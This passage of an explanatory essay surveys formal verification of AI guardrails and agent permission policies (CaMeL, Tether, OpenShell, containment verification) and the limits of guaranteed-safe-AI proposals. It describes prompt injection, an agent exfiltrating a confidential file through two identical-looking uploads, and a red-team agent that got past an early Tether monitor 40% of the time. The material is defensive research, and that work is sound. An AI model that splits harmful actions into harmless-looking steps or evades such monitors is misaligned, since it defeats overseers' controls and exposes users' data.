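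Guarantees from procedures around the model still hold after more of these changes. The proof for erase-and-check depends only on the filter, so it still holds if a developer replaces the main model. The bound that Emde and colleagues derived for narrow-purpose chatbots contains only the small model's probabilities, so it also holds for a new main model or system prompt, provided that the software checks each response against the probabilities the main model actually used.

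For a proof about the model itself, a developer can record a cryptographic hash of the parameters, tokeniser, system prompt and software. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one bit changes. Before it starts, the service can compare the hashes of its files with those in the certificate. This detects a changed file, but not a change in the order in which numbers are added, which can vary between two runs of the same files.

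## Agents: proving limits on actions

An agent can refuse in words and still issue a harmful command, so a useful guarantee has to limit its actions. The software that carries out the agent's commands can enforce such a limit.

### Open inputs and harmless-looking steps

Anyone who controls a web page, file or tool output that an agent reads can plant instructions in it, an attack called prompt injection. A 1,000-token web page has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible versions, and the agent's actions determine which page it reads next. The sampling certificates described earlier for conversations apply only to prompts from a stated source, and nobody can state the source of everything an agent might read.

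*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. In its example, an agent with access to a confidential inventory file first uploads a harmless status report to an outside website. It then overwrites the report file with the inventory and uploads that file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a filter that checks one command at a time has to allow both or block both.

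### Model checking a language model's decisions

For small, fully described tasks, it is possible to verify the model's choices themselves. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do this with model checking, a method that explores every state a system can reach. The user describes the task as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the possible actions in each state, and the probability of each next state. The tool then works as follows:

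1. It writes the current state as a prompt, such as "You are at position 4. Which way do you move?"
2. It runs the language model once and reads an action from the answer. If it finds no valid action, it uses a default.
3. It adds every state to which this action can lead, with its probability.
4. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear.

The result contains only probabilities, with no open choices, so a program called Storm can compute the exact chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. For example, if a move leads to position A, position B or a hole with probability ⅓ each, the chance of eventually falling in is ⅓ × (chance from A) + ⅓ × (chance from B) + ⅓. Each position gives one such equation, and Storm solves them together.

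Gross and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes, and it slips sideways two thirds of the time. The last column shows the result for a conventional agent trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

| Task | Unsafe event | Reachable states | Probability with the language models | Trained agent |
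|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Running out of fuel | 6 to 11 | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Falling into the water | 4 to 17 | 0 for one model, 0.96 to 0.98 for four | 0.18 |
| Stock market | Going bankrupt | 48 to 691 | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one, timeout for one | 0 |

Mistral 7B was the only model that never fell into the water, but it could reach only 4 positions, too few to get to the goal, since the shortest path visits 7. The figures match an agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row, which has no holes. Such an agent satisfies the safety property without completing the task, like a chatbot that refuses everything.

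The method doesn't need to analyse the network, so the model's architecture and size affect only the time per answer. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, the smallest of the five models but a reasoning model, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, while the others each took 14 seconds or less. The result applies to one combination of model, prompt wording, answer parser and random seed. Changing any of them can change an action and therefore the reachable states.

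The tool also requires the agent to be memoryless, meaning its action depends only on the current state, so Frozen Lake needs at most one prompt per state. If the prompt also contained the history, the agent could act differently at the same position depending on how it got there, and each history would need its own run. With up to three possible outcomes per move, there are up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories of 20 moves. Real agents keep such a history in their context. A web search also has far more than three possible outcomes, and nobody has a table of their probabilities.

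### Proving the policy instead of the network

Another approach verifies the software around the model rather than predicting what the model will do. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the AI as an "unconstrained oracle" that may choose any action the software can express, and requires the software to enforce its policy whatever the AI chooses. Because the proof concerns only the software and the policy, it is no harder for a model with a trillion parameters than for one with a billion. It also covers prompt injection, because it already allows for any action an injected prompt could lead the model to choose.

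Suppose a company's support agent is allowed only to read customer files and to send e-mail to company addresses. Can any sequence of these actions send the contents of a file outside the company?

An SMT solver, the kind of program that searched for violations in small networks, can answer this. Let D₁ and D₂ record whether the agent has read a customer file before its first and second action. The solver can't know what the model will write in an e-mail, so the query assumes that anything the agent sends after reading a file may contain the file's contents. For two actions, the constraints are:

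D₁ = false;

D₂ = D₁ or (action₁ is "read a customer file");

the policy permits action₁ and action₂;

D₂ is true, and action₂ sends something to an outside destination.

E-mail is the only permitted way to send anything, and the policy requires a company address. The last constraint requires an address outside the company. No address can meet both requirements, so the answer is UNSAT.

Now suppose the company adds a general permission to make web requests so that the agent can look up delivery times. The solver returns SAT with a counterexample in which the agent reads a customer file and then sends a request to an outside server. Each permission seems reasonable by itself, but the violation is possible only when the agent has both.

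The company could allow web requests only while D is false. A web request then requires D to be false and a violation requires it to be true, so the answer is UNSAT again. This result also covers sequences of any length, because no permitted action can break the rule from any state, whether D is true or false. But the agent can't search the web once it has read a customer file, unless the company starts a new session in which the model has no access to the old one.

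*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* describes an earlier system that also imposes hard constraints instead of trying to detect prompt injections. Before each action, an analyser checks the agent's state against the policy and raises an error if the action would break a rule.

### OpenShell and the comparison of policies

OpenShell is open-source software from NVIDIA that runs agents in sandboxes, environments with limited access to the outside. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor outside the agent's own process checks every outbound request against a policy, which can allow reading from a service while blocking writing to it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys and inserts them into a request only after the request passes the checks, so the agent never holds them.

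Long-running agents often need permissions that nobody foresaw, and people may approve such requests without noticing what else they allow. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents a policy prover for this problem. It translates policies into logical formulas for the SMT solver Z3. A containment query asks:

is there a request that the new policy permits and the boundary policy forbids?

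If the boundary allows only reading from a code-hosting service, a new rule that permits reading one project gives UNSAT, so an operator could approve it safely. A rule that permits any request to that project gives SAT, and the counterexample could be a request that deletes a file. Watson traces the method to earlier work at Amazon Web Services, where engineers proved properties of access policies for rented servers, user accounts and file storage. Like an agent's permissions, those policies set out who may do what to which resource.

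These queries are much easier than those about networks because a policy has few conditions, and people wrote them to be understood. But if the policy language is too expressive, no program can always determine whether one policy permits more than another. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, writes that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an existing language for access rules, partly because a program can always make this comparison between Cedar policies.

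Sistla and colleagues point out that the formal checks in OpenShell and Cedar examine single actions. They can show that a web request exceeds a boundary, but checking the customer-file example requires a record of what the agent has already read. Raman describes policies about sequences of events as a future step for OpenShell.

### Separating instructions from data

A design called CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, changes how the agent plans. One language model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes a short program, for example:

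invoice = find_latest_invoice(customer)

send_email(accounts_department, invoice)

The invoice can't add a line to this program, even if the invoice contains the words "also forward the customer list", because the model that wrote the program never reads it. If the program needs a detail from untrusted text, such as an amount, a second model that can't use any tools extracts it. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. If a document supplied the recipient's address, for example, the policy can block the e-mail or require the user's approval.

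The design protects the user's instructions from outside interference. It doesn't make the agent refuse a harmful request from the user, because the planning model treats that request as trusted. Only the policy can stop the resulting actions.

Sistla and colleagues add that such designs assume that each tool's effects are known in advance. A tool that sends e-mail has a clear effect, but coding agents mostly write commands and scripts, and one script can read a dozen files and contact three servers.

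### What Lean proves about Tether

Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, determines what a command does by running it in isolation:

1. It runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system and holds back all network requests.
2. It records the program's system calls, the requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or contact a server.
3. It translates these calls into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
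4. It checks each action against the policy. If the policy permits all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

Every file has a confidentiality label of public, internal, sensitive or secret, in increasing order. A copy takes on the label of its source. In the inventory example, the status report starts as public, so the policy permits the first upload. Copying the inventory changes the report's label to sensitive, so the policy blocks the second upload even though the command is the same. Passing the data through temporary files would not avoid the block, because every copy keeps the label. Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, which rises to the highest level of anything the agent has read. A second set of labels marks data as trusted or untrusted.

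The policy, the labels and the rules for updating them are written in Lean, a programming language with a small trusted program that checks proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that, for every policy in this language, a permissive rule can't override a denial, nothing can bypass a policy marked as required, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

They also proved seven invariants for the policy used in their experiments. An invariant is a statement that remains true after every permitted action, so all seven hold for action sequences of any length.

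| Invariant | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent starts without secret data, none ever enters its context |
| No exfiltration | Secret data goes only to local hosts, and sensitive data only to those or the application's own services |
| No tainted escalation | The agent can't change its privilege level after it has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data |
| System integrity | The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions |
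| No tainted protected edits | After it has seen such data, the agent can change no protected files except caches |
| Host blocklist | The agent can't send anything to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | If the task has a list of allowed hosts, the agent can contact only those, local hosts and the application's services |

The argument for the first invariant shows that T, the label of the agent's context, never exceeds "sensitive". T starts at or below that level by assumption. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network changes T, and both replace it with the higher of T and the label of the new data. The policy permits these actions only if the new data's label is at most "sensitive", so no step can raise T above that level. The full proof also has to show that secret data can't lose its label when the agent copies it.

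Sistla and colleagues had a language model help write the proofs, which is safe because Lean checks every step. The invariants also make the policy easier to review. The policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, but a reader who wants to know whether secrets can leak needs to understand only one line of the table.

### How much of Tether the proofs cover

All of these theorems concern the 11 kinds of abstract action. The translation of system calls into these actions has not been proved correct, and if it misses a copy, the copied data can keep a label that is too low. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations with known results and comparing Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also told an AI agent to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate was 40% against the first version of Tether and 0% against the third, after repairs to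 gaps in the tracing. The first version was vulnerable because it translated system calls incompletely, which proofs about abstract actions could not reveal.

Tether labels data conservatively, as if it had flowed everywhere it could have. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first, even if the script wrote only the date. This causes false alarms. For example, a search through all files opens the secret ones, and Tether can't detect whether the search used their contents.

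The table compares Tether with Auto Mode on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Auto Mode is a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. In the last row, that model also received Tether's policy in writing.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
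| Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes background processes and databases. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running drafts of it on benchmark data, so the results don't show how it would perform on new tasks. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging the content of what the agent wrote, which no monitor of this kind can do. The language model has an advantage on those runs, but it missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

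### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Tether's proofs depend on an operating system, a network proxy and other programs that could contain errors. Proving such software correct used to be extremely slow. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, whose proof took years of expert work.

AI is changing this quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test names a function and says what counts as a failure, so the researchers could turn it into a specification:

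for every input of less than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks from 239 entry points in the libraries, assuming a particular model of the processor and of Linux. They apply to the compiled code, so they don't require trust in the compiler. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Trying to prove the libraries correct also uncovered hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in the XML parser libexpat.

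The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so these input classes are far larger than the set of 10⁹⁴ possible additions to a prompt. The proofs are still possible because programs have structure. For example, if a loop reads one byte at a time and never moves past the end of its buffer, a single argument covers inputs of every length. Trained networks rarely have structure that allows this, and even the best verifiers still fail on many properties of tiny transformers.

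The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* concludes that applying formal methods to the learned component itself is a "nonstarter". It cites compact proofs, the method that turned an explanation of a tiny transformer into a bound on its accuracy. The computation required grew almost as the cube of the model's width, so a model 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much, even for the same toy task. The software around the model has become a much more promising target for formal methods.

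But the library proofs show only that the code doesn't crash. They wouldn't rule out the programming error that let text through after Anthropic's classifier had flagged a response, because that error caused no crash. Ruling it out would require a specification such as "the service sends no token after a flag", which someone would have to think to write.

### What these proofs miss

A permission policy doesn't prevent harm through actions that it permits. The support agent is allowed to send e-mail to company addresses, so it can send an employee a threat or a false invoice. A coding agent that is allowed to edit a file can put a deliberate flaw in it. If a user asks an agent how to make a weapon, the answer is text on the user's screen, which most policies don't treat as an action. For requests like this, developers still depend on refusal training and filters.

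The policy itself may be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports arguably incorrect specifications in 80 of the 161 entries in a benchmark for verified programs, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. A specification can also fail without anyone noticing. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI system was given the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45) and translated it into a formal theorem in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes. A security policy can have the same defect. For example, "No file labelled secret leaves the company" is easy to prove if nobody has labelled any files.

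Data can also leave through channels that the model of the system omits. In the customer-file example, the proof treats every company address as internal, but a company mailing list may have outside members. Tether blocks several ways of moving data that it can't trace. So far, it reads encrypted web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests.

The tools that run verified code can contain errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. Tether's prototype runs its policies in Lean, and Sistla and colleagues list the runtime among the components they trust without proof.

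### Can anyone prove that a whole system is safe?

The guarantees above cover only what happens inside a computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious framework with three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the outside world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

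The Frozen Lake experiment is a small example with all three components. The grid with its slip probabilities is the world model, "don't fall into the water" is the specification, and Storm is the verifier. The difficulty is that a result of 0.18 is correct only if the ice is as slippery as the model assumes.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that threats such as engineered diseases involve biology and human behaviour too complex to model precisely. Predictions would also depend on starting conditions that nobody can measure. Unlike a proof about software, which applies to every exact copy, a proof about a machine holds only while that machine stays in the condition the proof assumes, so someone would have to keep inspecting it.

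Small errors in the model also accumulate. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε in total. Over n steps, the true probability of an accident can then exceed the computed one by up to

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of 0.01%, this is about 1% for 100 steps, which may be acceptable, but 63% for 10,000 steps, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful.

Supporters reasonably reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to represent uncertainty, for example by giving a range for each probability and letting the verifier assume the worst value in the range. Tether does something similar when it treats every possible flow of data as a real one. The guarantee then holds despite errors within the stated range. But the ranges have to contain the true probabilities, and if they are very wide, the verifier can prove safety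 only for an AI that does almost nothing. Loose bounds on a transformer involve the same trade-off.

Another reply is to choose properties that don't require a model of the whole world. A laboratory could prove that its DNA synthesis machine never produces a sequence on an official list of dangerous ones, which requires a model of the machine and its software, whereas proving that it never produces anything harmful to people would require a model of human biology. Moon and Varshney's approach covers only properties of the first kind, which software can enforce at the boundary between the AI and its surroundings.

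AI may also make world models easier to build, as it has done for software proofs. The evidence is mixed even for software, where the thing to be modelled is written down in full. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading language models wrote formal models of existing systems. Almost all were valid in form, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. In one case, Claude was asked to model a particular program that keeps several servers consistent, but it essentially reproduced the general algorithm from a well-known paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with the program. For software, researchers can find such mistakes by running the program and the model on the same inputs. Nobody can run that comparison for a pandemic, so the critics' objection is strongest for the dangers that Dalrymple and colleagues most want to exclude.
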